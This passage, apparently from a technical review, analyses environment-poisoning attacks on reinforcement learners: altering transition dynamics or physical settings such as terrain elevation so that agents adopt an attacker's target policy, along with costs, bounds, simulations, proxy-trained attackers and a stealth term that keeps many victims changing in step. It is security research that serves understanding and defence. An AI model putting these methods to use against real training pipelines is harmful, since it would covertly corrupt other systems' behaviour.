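Weighting by visits makes assessment difficult because the result depends on the agent's current policy. An agent that follows "stay" in the original three-state environment spends 71 percent of its time in High, so moving 0.4 of probability to Low measures 0.57. Once the agent has adopted "leave", it no longer uses the altered row, and the same attack measures zero. Any attack that changes only non-target actions would look harmless by this measure after it succeeded, however extreme the change.

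Xu and colleagues weight KL divergence by visits. Their measure, the KL divergence rate, is the average divergence per step as the victim moves through the altered environment. It compares the victim's current policy in the altered environment with the target policy in the original one. The original dynamics are in the denominator, so the rate is infinite if the victim ever makes a transition that was impossible in the original environment.

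The logarithm splits this cost into two parts, one for the changed dynamics and one for the difference between the victim's policy and the target policy. The total is low only if both parts are low, but it can be high just because the victim has not yet learned the target policy, even if the changed dynamics are plausible. The second part is infinite whenever the victim might take an action that the target policy never takes, so a practical implementation has to give such actions a small probability under the target policy.

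### How retention limits the margin

A larger $\delta$ does limit the attacker, even though it permits new transitions. In the two-state example under average reward, "stay" must lead to High with probability at least $0.9\delta$. If the target's own rows stay unchanged, the earlier formula for the margin then gives a maximum of

$$\frac{0.5-0.9\delta}{3-1.8\delta}.$$

| Retention parameter $\delta$ | Lowest chance that "stay" leads to High | Largest margin |
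|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.145 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.121 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.024 |
| 0.556 | 0.50 | 0 |

An attacker who must keep 30 percent of every original probability can still achieve more than half of the maximum margin. Attacks that change only non-target actions' transitions remain possible until the attacker must keep about 56 percent. An attacker who can also improve the transitions for "leave" can succeed for any $\delta$ below about 0.71.

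With the value of 0.0001 that Rakhsha and colleagues use in both papers, an attacker could cut the chance that "stay" leads to High from 0.9 to 0.00009, or about once in 11,000 tries. The transition is still possible, as the proof of ergodicity requires, but an agent might never see it. A row can change by up to 1.9998 out of a maximum of 2. The attacker minimises the cost, though, so an attack need not use all this freedom. In the example, with a margin of 0.1, "stay" still leads to High a quarter of the time.

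A small $\delta$ also causes the problem for planners described earlier, in which the long-run score can be a poor guide to what the agent earns in a task of limited length. Rakhsha and colleagues attribute this to a long mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the agent's starting state stops mattering.

Suppose the attacker rewrites every row of the two-state example so that "leave" keeps the agent in High with probability 0.9999 and Low leads to High with probability 0.0001. "Stay" now leads to High as rarely as $\delta=0.0001$ allows. In the long run, "leave" scores 0.5 and "stay" scores almost 0, so the margin is about 0.5. But over the first 1,000 steps, an agent that follows "leave" averages 0.95 per step if it starts in High and 0.05 if it starts in Low. If it starts in Low, the margin over those steps is only 0.047. An attacker who needed a margin of 0.1 within that time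 would fail, even though the long-run margin is well above 0.1.

A small $\delta$ can also slow down learners. Rakhsha and colleagues use the example of UCRL, a learning algorithm for average reward that favours actions whose results are still uncertain. They quote a bound on its regret after $T$ steps that is proportional to the environment's diameter and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to $\sqrt{T}$. If the diameter doubles, the learner needs about four times as many steps for the same bound on its average regret. They therefore recommend choosing $\delta$ so that the diameter does not become too large for the number of training steps available.

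The diameter in this guarantee is the longest average time the agent needs to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each trip. If the attacker can rewrite the row for Low, a small $\delta$ can make the diameter very large, because the chance of returning from Low to High can fall to $0.5\delta$. The return then takes $2/\delta$ steps on average, or 20,000 steps at $\delta=0.0001$.

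A non-target-only attack cannot do this. It leaves the target policy's transitions unchanged, so the agent can still travel by following that policy, and the diameter is at most the policy's longest expected travel time. In the example, that time is two steps for any $\delta$. The warning about the diameter therefore matters little for non-target-only attacks, the kind that Rakhsha and colleagues recommend using on learners.

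### When one setting changes many rows

All the constraints so far apply to one row at a time. In a physical environment, a single cause often determines many rows. If a floor becomes more slippery, every movement across it changes, including those the attacker wants the agent to make.

In inventory management, which Rakhsha and colleagues use to motivate attacks on transitions, different state-action pairs can also share a next-state distribution. In a simple model, the next day's stock is today's stock plus the order, minus demand, so having two units and ordering three leads to the same distribution as having three and ordering two. If the target policy takes one of these actions and not the other, a rival who shifts demand changes the transitions for both pairs. To change only the non-target pair, the rival would have to see each order and respond to it separately.

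A warehouse that holds up to ten units has 66 feasible combinations of stock and order, each with its own row of transition probabilities. The attacker has 660 numbers to choose if every row can change independently, but only ten if all the rows depend on the same demand distribution. The new stock also cannot exceed the old stock plus the order, whatever the demand.

Coupling between rows can make an attack impossible. Suppose a single setting $k$ multiplies every chance of reaching High in the two-state example, so that "stay" leads there with probability $0.9k$, while "leave" and Low each lead there with probability $0.5k$. "Stay" is then better at every positive value of $k$, so no setting installs "leave", although the attack would be easy if the rows were independent.

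A different coupling might suit the attacker. If a setting lowers the chance that "stay" leads to High by $x$ and raises the chance for "leave" by the same amount, "leave" becomes better once $x$ exceeds 0.2. When $x$ is about 0.26, its advantage is 0.1. Which rows each setting changes, and in which direction, therefore matters more than how many settings the attacker can reach.

In the grid world that Xu and colleagues took from Rabinovich and colleagues, the transition rows are coupled because the chance of moving between two neighbouring cells depends on their relative elevation. Raising an interior cell therefore affects the four moves into it and the four out of it. On a four-by-four grid, 16 elevations determine all 64 rows.

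Changing elevations is a plausible way to alter a landscape, but the resulting changes to the dynamics can still be large. In a version with two goals, Xu and colleagues report an attack that increased the probability of staying still by 0.793 for one action. The action's other transition probabilities must fall by the same total, so the absolute changes sum to at least 1.59.

Metelli and colleagues provide a general way to describe such limits. Their configurable MDP includes a set $\mathcal{P}$ of available transition models, such as those produced by a driver's choice of tyres and engine settings or a city's choice of traffic-light timings. They note that changing an environment is usually more expensive and more constrained than changing a policy. They choose the environment and policy together to help the agent earn the most reward, but the same description can apply to an attacker who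 must choose $\widehat{P}$ from $\mathcal{P}$. The retention constraint is the special case in which $\mathcal{P}$ contains every model that keeps enough of each original probability.

In *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments* (2019), a paper on configurable MDPs, a supervisor also changes the environment to influence an agent, in this case to learn which of its policy parameters the agent can control. A parameter might be zero because the agent cannot change it, or because it is useless in the current environment. To find out which, the supervisor chooses a new configuration in which the best policy would need a value well away from zero, and observes whether the agent adjusts. This resembles policy teaching, except that the supervisor wants information about the agent and does not need it to adopt a complete target policy.

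Another possible limit is smoothness. *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies configurable environments under Lipschitz conditions. Applied to transitions, such a condition requires similar states and actions to have similar consequences. It would stop an attacker from changing one row drastically while leaving very similar rows alone, but it would not prevent every attack. In the two-state example, the rows for "stay" and "leave" originally differ by 0.8. After the non-target-only attack with a margin of 0.1, they differ by 0.5, so any limit on this difference that allows the original environment would also allow the poisoned one.

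If the attacker is limited to realistic settings and every available setting also changes the target's rows, the convex method for non-target-only attacks no longer applies. Blending two models may not help either, because there may be no available setting that produces the blend. For example, suppose one action succeeds with probability $\theta$ and another, which needs two successful steps, with probability $\theta^2$. An equal blend of the models for $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$ gives both actions a success rate of 0.5, which no single value of $\theta$ can produce. The upper bounds on cost that Rakhsha and colleagues obtain by constructing particular altered rows may therefore not apply to an attacker limited to physical settings.

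Checking a particular set of parameter values is still easy, because the comparison with neighbour policies works for any ergodic MDP, however the attacker produced it. If the attacker can change only one or two parameters, an assessor can run this check over a fine grid of values.

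## Steering an agent while it is still learning

An attacker changes a planner's model only once, but must supply a learner with poisoned transitions throughout training. The attacker still uses a single poisoned model, computed before training begins.

### Drawing each next state from the poisoned model

Rakhsha and colleagues give a template for this attack. When the attacker changes only transitions, it works as follows:

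1. Before training, find transitions $\widehat{P}$ that make the target policy best by the margin $\epsilon$ and differ from the real ones only for non-target actions. The row-by-row method described earlier does this.
2. At each step, observe the state $s_t$ and the learner's action $a_t$.
3. If $a_t$ is the target policy's action, let the environment proceed as usual. If not, draw the next state from $\widehat{P}(s_t,a_t,\cdot)$.

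In the two-state example with a margin of 0.1, the attack changes only the "stay" row, lowering the probability that "stay" leads to High from 0.9 to 0.25. The attacker can do this by letting the real environment choose the next state and, whenever "stay" leads to High, diverting the agent to Low 72 percent of the time. The agent then reaches High on $0.9\times0.28=0.25$ of its tries. The attacker overrides the environment on 65 percent of the steps on which the learner chooses "stay", which is half the row change of 1.30. For any row, half the row change is the smallest share of outcomes the attacker can override to produce that change.

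The attacker uses the same $\widehat{P}$ throughout. The formal definition of an online attack allows a different model at every step, so an attacker who could follow the learner's progress might do better. But with a fixed model, the attacker needs to observe only states and actions, not the learner's current estimates.

### Measuring mismatch and cost

Rakhsha and colleagues measure success by the average mismatch, which is the share of the first $T$ steps on which the learner's action differs from the target policy's:

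$$\mathrm{AvgMiss}(T)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}[a_t\neq\pi_\dagger(s_t)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, mismatches can occur only in High, because the agent has no choice in Low. Without an attack, a good learner would settle on "stay", and its average mismatch would approach 5/6.

The average cost charges the attacker for the rows the learner actually uses. With $c(s,a)$ again standing for the change to a row, the cost of an attack on transitions alone is

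$$\mathrm{AvgCost}(T)=\frac{1}{T}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Rakhsha and colleagues consider $p=1$ the most relevant choice for attacks on learners, whereas they prefer $p=\infty$ for attacks on planners. With $p=1$, the average cost is the mean row change per step, and half of it is the share of steps on which the attacker has to override the environment.

### Why a learner with low regret adopts the target policy

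The learner receives all its experience from the poisoned environment, where the target policy is the best one. A learner that performs well there must therefore follow the target policy most of the time. For average reward, Lemma 2 of both papers puts a number on this:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AvgMiss}(T)]\;\le\;\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon\,T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]+2\max_s|V(s)|\Big)$$

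Here $V$ is again the target policy's value function, and both $V$ and the regret are defined in the poisoned environment. The factor $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest frequency with which any neighbour policy visits the state where it deviates from the target. In the example this is 0.4, the share of time that an agent following the altered "stay" spends in High.

The proof starts from the cost of a single deviation. By the neighbour identity, an action that differs from the target's has a Q-value at least $\epsilon/\mu_{\max}$ below the value of the state. In the example, this loss is $0.1/0.4=0.25$. Rearranging the Bellman equation then gives the learner's reward at each step:

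$$R(s_t,a_t)=\rho+V(s_t)-\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]-\big[V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The last bracket is zero when the learner takes the target's action and at least $\epsilon/\mu_{\max}$ when it does not. When we add up the expected rewards over $T$ steps, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the first and last. These two values can offset at most $2\max|V|$ of what the learner loses by deviating, and the rest appears as regret. In the example, this bound is 1, the reward from a single step in High.

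The argument doesn't depend on how the learner picks its actions, so it covers any algorithm, including one whose choices depend on everything it has seen. The bound cannot be improved in general. In the poisoned example, an agent that always chooses "stay" loses 0.1 per step and deviates on 40 percent of its steps, which exactly matches the bound of $\frac{0.4}{0.1}\times0.1 = 0.4$.

If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the mismatch bound shrinks towards zero. UCRL's regret bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so its mismatch bound roughly halves each time training becomes four times as long. The learner still meets its low-regret guarantee while receiving a reward of 0.5 per step instead of the 0.833 available without the attacker, because the guarantee covers only the environment the learner experiences.

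### Learners that discount the future

For discounted reward, Rakhsha and colleagues count suboptimal steps instead of regret. A step is suboptimal if the learner takes an action that no policy scoring within $\epsilon'$ of the best would take in that state. After a successful attack, every other policy scores at least $\epsilon$ less than the target. In Lemma 3 of the 2021 paper, they therefore set $\epsilon'=\epsilon$ and conclude that the average mismatch equals the share of suboptimal steps.

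The lemma is slightly wrong when $\epsilon' = \epsilon$. The definition counts a policy that falls short by exactly $\epsilon'$ as near-optimal, and the minimal attack usually leaves some policy short by exactly $\epsilon$. In the two-state example that policy is "stay", so the learner could choose it forever without taking a step that counts as suboptimal. Setting $\epsilon'$ slightly below $\epsilon$ fixes this.

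Q-learning shows what this means in practice. Suppose that after $N$ steps every Q-value the learner has estimated is within $\epsilon'/2$ of the truth. The action that looks best in a state is then at most $\epsilon'$ worse than the one that is best, so the policy of always taking it scores within $\epsilon'$ of the optimum. Only the target policy scores that well. From then on, the learner departs from the target only when it explores, meaning that it tries a random action to keep learning. If it explores with probability $\beta$, the expected number of suboptimal steps is at most

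$$N+\beta\,(T-N).$$

Dividing by $T$ gives a mismatch that falls towards $\beta$ but need not fall any further.

This argument requires highly accurate estimates. With $\gamma=0.99$, "leave" has a score of 0.5, which corresponds to an ordinary discounted sum of about 50. For a margin of 0.1, the learner's estimates would have to be within 0.05 of the true values, or one part in a thousand. A real learner may choose correctly much sooner, because an error that affects both actions equally does not change which one looks better.

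### Why the attacker leaves the target's own transitions alone

Both results on mismatch hold for any attack that makes the target policy best by the margin, including one that also improves the target's own transitions. Attacks that improve those transitions often required the smallest changes against a planner. Against a learner, however, the attacker's total change grows each time the learner uses a changed row, and a learner that has adopted the target policy uses the target's rows at every step.

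One attack in the two-state example moves about 0.26 of probability in each of High's rows, so that "leave" leads to High with probability 0.76 and "stay" with probability 0.64. Its largest row change is only 0.53, compared with 1.30 for the non-target-only attack. But a fully compliant learner spends 68 percent of its time in High, and the attacker must make a change of 0.53 at each of those steps. The average change settles at 0.36 per step and stays there for as long as training continues.

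The non-target-only attack has an attack cost of 1.30 for each mismatch and zero for any other step. Its total is lower than that of the attack on both rows once mismatches make up less than about 27 percent of all steps. Over 100,000 steps, the attack on both rows would total roughly 36,000, while the non-target-only attack would total 1,300 if the learner chose "stay" 1,000 times. If training ended while the learner was still experimenting, changing both rows could give the lower total.

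For average reward, the general bound on the cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AvgCost}(T)]\;\le\;\frac{c_{\max}}{T}\,K^{1/p},\qquad K=\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]+2\max_s|V(s)|\Big),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest row change and $K$ bounds the expected number of mismatches. For discounted reward, the expected number of suboptimal steps takes the place of $K$. In a joint attack, $c_{\max}$ also includes the price of any reward changes. With $p=1$, the bound is just the largest row change multiplied by the bound on average mismatch. The total cost can keep growing as the learner makes occasional mistakes, but if regret grows more slowly than $T$, the cost per step goes to zero.

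Rakhsha and colleagues warn that an attack on the target's own rows may have an average cost that does not go to zero over time. This depends on measuring cost with $p=1$. With $p=2$, a constant cost at every step gives a norm proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average, which divides by $T$, goes to zero as $T$ grows. Using $p=1$ makes sense if what matters is how often the attacker has to intervene.

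Leaving the target policy's transitions unchanged also limits the margin by which it can outperform other policies. To exceed 0.167 in the example, an attacker would have to keep altering the transitions of "leave" indefinitely to improve it, or change rewards as well. Rakhsha and colleagues' 2020 guarantee for online attacks that change only transitions applies only when their sufficient condition holds.

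### How many steps the guarantee needs

The theorems say what happens eventually. To see how long that might take, we can put the regret bound for UCRL into the two-state example. The bound that the 2021 paper quotes is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\;\le\;34\,D\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\,\log(T/q)},$$

which holds with probability $1-q$, where $D$ is now the diameter of the poisoned environment. In the example with a margin of 0.1, $D$ is 2, and there are two states and at most two actions per state. With a failure probability $q$ of 0.05, the regret is at most

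$$34\times2\times2\times\sqrt{2T\log(20T)}=136\sqrt{2T\log(20T)}.$$

Using this as the expected regret in Lemma 2, with $\mu_{\max}/\epsilon=4$, gives

$$\mathrm{AvgMiss}(T)\;\le\;544\sqrt{\frac{2\log(20T)}{T}}+\frac{4}{T}.$$

The last term is negligible. The bound falls below 1 when $T$ exceeds $544^2\times2\log(20T)$. The logarithm is about 19.2 at the solution, so this takes roughly 11.4 million steps. Before that, the theorem allows the learner to disagree with the target policy on every step.

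Lemma 2 requires the expected regret, but the UCRL bound can fail with probability 0.05. If the learner earned no reward when the UCRL bound failed, its regret would be 0.5 per step, which would add 0.1 to the mismatch bound. Allowing for this raises the threshold to about 14 million steps.

Even a bound just below 1 is of no use to an assessor here, because a learner that chose "stay" at every opportunity would have a long-run mismatch of only 0.4. The bound falls below 0.4 only after about 78 million steps and reaches 0.01 after about 170 billion.

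A larger margin shortens the wait, because each deviation then costs the learner more:

| Margin | "Stay" leads to High with probability | Row change | Learner's loss per deviation | Steps until the mismatch bound falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.389 | 1.02 | 0.111 | 63 million |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 1.30 | 0.250 | 11 million |
| 0.15 | 0.071 | 1.66 | 0.429 | 3.6 million |

At larger margins, each mismatch has a higher attack cost, but the attacker can expect fewer mismatches. For a given regret, the bound on total attack cost is proportional to the row change divided by the loss per deviation. This ratio is 9.2 at a margin of 0.05, 5.2 at 0.10 and 3.9 at 0.15. A larger margin may therefore reduce the total attack cost against a learner, whereas an attacker facing a planner has no reason to exceed the margin that the planner's behaviour requires.

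These waiting times reflect how cautious the regret bound is, and are a poor guide to how quickly a learner would comply. After trying "stay" and "leave" 100 times each, which takes about 450 steps, a learner would typically have seen them lead to High about 25 and 50 times respectively. That difference is nearly four times its standard error. UCRL is more cautious than this simple comparison and would take longer, but nothing in the example requires millions of steps.

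### What happened in simulation

In 2021, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues ran the online attack on the four-state chain and the nine-state navigation task from their planning experiments. They used UCRL for average reward and Q-learning for discounted reward, with $\gamma=0.99$ and an exploration rate of 0.001. The margin was 0.1 and the reward in $s_0$ was −2.5. They averaged the results over 20 runs, each lasting 100,000 steps on the chain and 500,000 on the navigation task.

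They compared a non-target-only joint attack with a joint attack that could change every transition row and reward, and with no attack. In both environments and for both learners, they found the non-target-only attack highly effective: the learner followed the target policy, at low cost to the attacker. The unrestricted attack had a high cost because the attacker kept changing the target's own rewards and transitions, so its cumulative cost grew in proportion to time. They present these results as curves, with cost axes that stop at 0.6 per step for the chain and 0.15 for the navigation task.

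The learners followed the target policy far sooner than the theory guarantees. The whole run on the chain took 100,000 steps, less than a hundredth of the 11 million in the two-state calculation. UCRL's regret bound is uninformative for a run that short. The bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and the chain's rewards span a range of 3. Scaled to that range, the bound is at least 695,000 even if the diameter is as small as 1, but regret over 100,000 steps cannot exceed 300,000. The evidence for this speed therefore comes from the simulations rather than the theorems.

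Later in training, average mismatch and average cost kept falling for UCRL but levelled off for Q-learning. Rakhsha and colleagues attribute this difference to exploration. UCRL tries inferior actions less and less often as its estimates improve, while this version of Q-learning keeps taking random actions at a constant rate.

That explanation is right about the long run, but the effect is tiny. With two actions, a random choice matches the target half the time, so exploring at a rate of 0.001 produces a mismatch on about one step in 2,000. The mismatch plots run from 0 to 1, so a floor that low would look like zero. If a plateau is visible, it is more likely because Q-learning was still converging. At this exploration rate, a run of 100,000 steps contains only about 100 exploratory actions, so the learner has little chance to correct a wrong estimate of an action it has stopped choosing.

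A falling average mismatch also does not by itself show that UCRL is still improving, because the average includes every mistake since the start of training. If a learner followed the target policy perfectly from step 10,000 onwards, its average would still halve between steps 50,000 and 100,000.

If the learner never stops exploring, the attacker has to keep intervening. In the two-state example, a Q-learner that had otherwise adopted "leave" would still try "stay" about 250 times in every million steps, and the attacker would have to override about 160 of those outcomes. If the attacker stopped, the learner would discover from these tries where "stay" really leads, and could eventually switch back to it.

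The Q-learning results come from joint attacks, so they do not show how Q-learning responds when only transitions change. The direct evidence on transition-only attacks comes from Rakhsha and colleagues, who tested them on UCRL in 2020, again over 20 runs with a margin of 0.1. The non-target-only attack made the learner follow the target policy while the attack's average cost declined. When attacks changed every row, their cumulative cost grew linearly. The pattern was the same on the chain and the navigation task.

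These tests are all small enough for the learner to keep a separate estimate for every state and action. They cover two algorithms, and both papers acknowledge that the experiments do not show which kinds of learner are most vulnerable. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks on learners that use neural networks, reports that attackers who alter feedback during training can force agents to follow target policies. The simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues support that statement for tables of four and nine states. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so what it learns in one state can change its choices in another. It also generally has no regret bound to use in Lemma 2. The 2021 paper leaves attacks on such learners to future work.

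## Attacking through physical settings when the environment or the learner is unknown

All the attacks described so far start from a complete transition table, which the attacker edits row by row. An attacker interfering with a robot's training probably wouldn't have such a table, but might be able to polish the floor or switch on a fan. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, argue that environment parameters such as gravity and friction are the part of a training set-up that outsiders can most easily reach. In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker changes the length of a pole that the agent has to balance.

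The attacker may not know in advance how changing a parameter will alter the transition probabilities. In their 2021 paper, Xu and colleagues therefore used a reinforcement learner as the attacker. It learns by trial and error which changes push a victim towards the target policy.

An earlier paper, *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), searched for altered dynamics that would bring an agent to a chosen state at a chosen time, using both random search and reinforcement learning. The agent's policy was fixed, so the altered dynamics changed what happened to the agent but not what it had learned.

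### Changing the environment at intervals

The 2021 attack divides the victim's training into periods called attack epochs. At the start of each epoch, the attacker looks at the victim's current policy and adjusts the environment's parameters. The victim then trains for a set number of steps in the altered environment, whose dynamics stay the same until the next epoch. Unlike in the online attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker does not have to watch every action and replace individual outcomes.

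An attacker who changes the setting in response to the learner can sometimes succeed where no fixed setting would. In the two-state example, the setting $k$ multiplies every chance of reaching High, and no fixed value of $k$ makes "leave" the better action. But suppose the learner tries one policy at a time for long stretches and keeps a running average for each action. If the attacker sets $k$ to 0.3 whenever the learner follows "stay" and restores it to 1 whenever the learner follows "leave", the learner will record that "stay" leads to High 27 percent of the time and "leave" 50 percent, and will then choose "leave".

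This works only because the learner assumes that the environment never changes. It is also fragile, because if the learner occasionally tried "stay" while $k$ was 1, it would reach High on 90 percent of those tries and might eventually switch back.

### The attacker as a second learner

Xu and colleagues describe the attack as two MDPs, one inside the other. The inner MDP is the victim's task. In the outer MDP, the attacker is the agent:

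- Its state is the victim's current policy, together with the changes the attacker has made so far.
- Its action is the next change to the parameters.
- Its transition probabilities describe how the victim's policy changes after an epoch of training in the altered environment.
- Its cost in each epoch combines the victim's distance from the target policy with the distance of the altered dynamics from the natural ones.

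The attacker uses standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms to learn to minimise the discounted sum of these costs. In each practice run, it starts with an untrained victim in the natural environment and keeps adjusting parameters until the victim complies or the epochs run out.

The cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence rate mentioned earlier. Write $P_i$ for the transition probabilities in epoch $i$, $\pi_i(a|s)$ for the probability that the victim takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_i(s)$ for the long-run share of time it spends in $s$. The cost is

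$$c_i=\sum_{s,a}\mu_i(s)\,\pi_i(a|s)\sum_{s',a'}P_i(s,a,s')\,\pi_i(a'|s')\,\log\frac{P_i(s,a,s')\,\pi_i(a'|s')}{P(s,a,s')\,\pi_\dagger(a'|s')}.$$

Its two parts, one for the changed dynamics and one for the victim's policy, are

$$c_i=\sum_{s,a}\mu_i(s)\,\pi_i(a|s)\,D\big(P_i(s,a,\cdot)\,\|\,P(s,a,\cdot)\big)+\sum_s\mu_i(s)\,D\big(\pi_i(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\dagger(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The table shows this calculation for the two-state example, with an attacker who can change only the "stay" row. The target policy chooses "leave" with probability 0.99 instead of 1 so that the cost stays finite.

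| Stage of the attack | Time in High | Cost from the dynamics | Cost from the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural environment, victim always stays | 0.83 | 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| "Stay" now leads to High with probability 0.25, victim still stays | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.84 | 2.32 |
| Same environment, victim always leaves | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The cost falls by 40 percent in the second row, although the victim's policy has not changed, because the victim spends less time in High, the only state where it deviates from the target policy. An attacker trained on this cost could therefore reduce it somewhat by keeping the victim away from states where it deviates.

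The formula also needs care in the episodic tasks for which Xu and colleagues designed the attack. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, its long-run share of time there is 1, so nothing it did on the way affects the cost. To avoid this, the attacker has to treat the end of an episode as a return to the start.

### Target policies that cover only some states

Rakhsha and colleagues require the target policy to specify an action in every state. In the 2021 attack by Xu and colleagues, the attacker chooses a set of target states and an action for each. In all other states, the target policy is defined as whatever the victim already does, so those states add nothing to the policy part of the cost.

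A partial target policy suits large environments, where an attacker might care about only one route or junction. It also makes the attack easier, since many complete policies satisfy it. Xu and colleagues report a success rate for the target states only, so a rate of 95 percent means that the victim takes the desired action in 95 percent of those states, not that the attack succeeds in 95 percent of training runs. If the target states form a path, one wrong action may take the victim off it.

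### Practising on a proxy

A real victim trains only once, so the attacker practises on a proxy, another learner doing the same task in the same environment. The attacker knows how the proxy learns and can restart it as often as needed. The attacker then applies the finished strategy to the victim, which may use a different algorithm.

Xu and colleagues argue that this should work because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm affects only how quickly the learner finds it. Rakhsha and colleagues use the same reasoning to attack a learner without knowing its algorithm. The reasoning holds if the final parameters make the target policy best and the victim learns well. If the attacker relies on timing, as in the example with $k$, the outcome depends on how the victim updates its policy, and practicing on one learner may not prepare the attacker well for another.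 Different algorithms can also rank different policies as best while they are still exploring. For example, Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, accounts for its own random actions when it estimates Q-values, so it may avoid a route that is risky for an agent that sometimes acts randomly.

The attacker still has to know the victim's current policy to choose the next change. If it can see only the victim's states and actions, it trains an encoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of behaviour into a short list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, the decoder, receives a state and the embedding and predicts the victim's action. During training, the embedding comes from one stretch of behaviour and the decoder predicts the actions in another, so the embedding has to represent the policy rather than a particular sequence of moves. In the 2021 experiments, the embedding consisted of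 five numbers.

### Results on the grid worlds

The 2021 paper tests the attack on Rabinovich and colleagues' grid with adjustable elevations. The victim loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, and the attacker wants it to take a path other than the best one. A second grid starts out flat and has two goals, worth 1 and 2 points. The victim would naturally go to the first, but the attacker wants it to go to the second. The victims use Q-learning, Sarsa or Monte Carlo learning, which updates its estimates only at the end of an episode.

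Xu and colleagues compare their attack with the one in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which changes the reward at each step in response to the victim's progress. They also test a stronger version of the reward attack that tackles the target states one at a time and freezes the victim's Q-values in each state once it complies. On the grid with elevations, the final success rates were:

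| Attack | Target states with the desired action |
|---|---|
| Changing elevations | 95% |
| Changing rewards and freezing Q-values | 85% |
| Changing rewards | 40% |

On the grid with two goals, changing elevations reached 94 percent and again did better than both reward attacks.

The comparison shows that an attacker can do well without changing the rewards or the learner's memory, but not that changing the environment is more powerful than changing the rewards, because the experiment does not measure elevation and reward changes on a common scale. Reward changes of unlimited size can install any policy, so the 40 percent reflects only what one reward attack achieved in a short training run.

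When the attacker practised on the same algorithm that the victim used, all three kinds of victim reached about 100 percent within 2,000 steps. When the algorithms differed, every combination passed 80 percent, Xu and colleagues' threshold for a successful transfer, within 3,000 steps. Strategies practised on Q-learning transferred slightly better than those practised on Sarsa, and much better than those practised on Monte Carlo learning. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to Q-learning's greater exploration and recommend proxies that explore a lot. However, the settings they list give all three algorithms the same exploration rate of 0.1, so differences in how the algorithms update their estimates may matter just as much.

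Hang Xu repeated these experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reports nearly 100 percent for the elevation attack instead of 95 percent, and the same 85 and 40 percent for the reward attacks. The attack took longer in the thesis, up to 4,000 steps against Q-learning and Sarsa victims and up to 10,000 against Monte Carlo victims, five times the figure in the 2021 paper. The thesis used a different algorithm to train the attacker, which may explain part of the difference. The attack's success on this grid therefore seems more reliable than its reported speed.

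The thesis also shows how the terrain changed. The target path now slopes down from start to finish, and the other routes are now rugged. Xu describes the changes as limited, and no cell rose or fell by more than about one unit. But all 16 cells changed height, seven of them up and nine down, so anyone with a map of the original terrain could have seen the difference.

### Attacking several learners at once

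Because a strategy can transfer between algorithms, the attacker can also use it on many victims that train separately. Xu gives the example of autonomous vehicles that each learn to handle heavy traffic in their own training environment. If one of them changed its behaviour long before the rest, it might attract attention, so the thesis adds a term to the cost that rewards the attacker for keeping the victims in step:

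$$C_i=\sum_n c_i^n-\beta H(q_i),\qquad q_i(n)=\frac{e^{\eta\,\omega_i^n}}{\sum_m e^{\eta\,\omega_i^m}}$$

Here $c_i^n$ is the usual cost for victim $n$, and $\omega_i^n$ is that victim's distance from the target policy. The entropy $H$ is largest when all the distances are equal. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the entropy counts relative to the total cost, and $\eta$ sets how sensitive the entropy is to differences between victims.

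The attacker trained on three proxies, one for each algorithm, and then attacked 15 victims, five for each algorithm. All 15 adopted the target behaviour within three epochs. A strategy trained on a single Q-learning proxy worked about as fast, but the victims' success rates varied much more, especially after the first epoch.

### When the environment is unknown too

To compute the divergence rate, the attacker must know the natural transition probabilities and how each parameter affects them. This is realistic for a small grid but not for most physical systems. In 2022, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich removed this requirement. They call their attack double-black-box because the attacker has no model of either the learner or the environment.

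The attacker again compresses the victim's behaviour into an embedding $z$, but two decoders now use it. One predicts the victim's next action, and the other predicts the next state from the current state and action. The attacker trains all three networks together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in\tau_2}\log f_\theta\big(a'|s',z(\tau_1)\big)+\log f_\phi\big(s'|s,a,z(\tau_1)\big)\Big],$$

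where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two different trajectories from the same epoch, and $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$ are the probabilities that the decoders assign to what actually happened. To do well, the embedding has to reflect both the policy and the dynamics.

The attacker also needs an example of the behaviour it wants, recorded in the natural environment. It encodes this as $z^*$ and replaces the divergence rate with

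$$c_i=(1-\omega)\left(1-\frac{z_i\cdot z^*}{\|z_i\|\,\|z^*\|}\right)+\omega\,\frac{\|e_i-e_0\|}{\|e_{\text{limit}}-e_0\|}.$$

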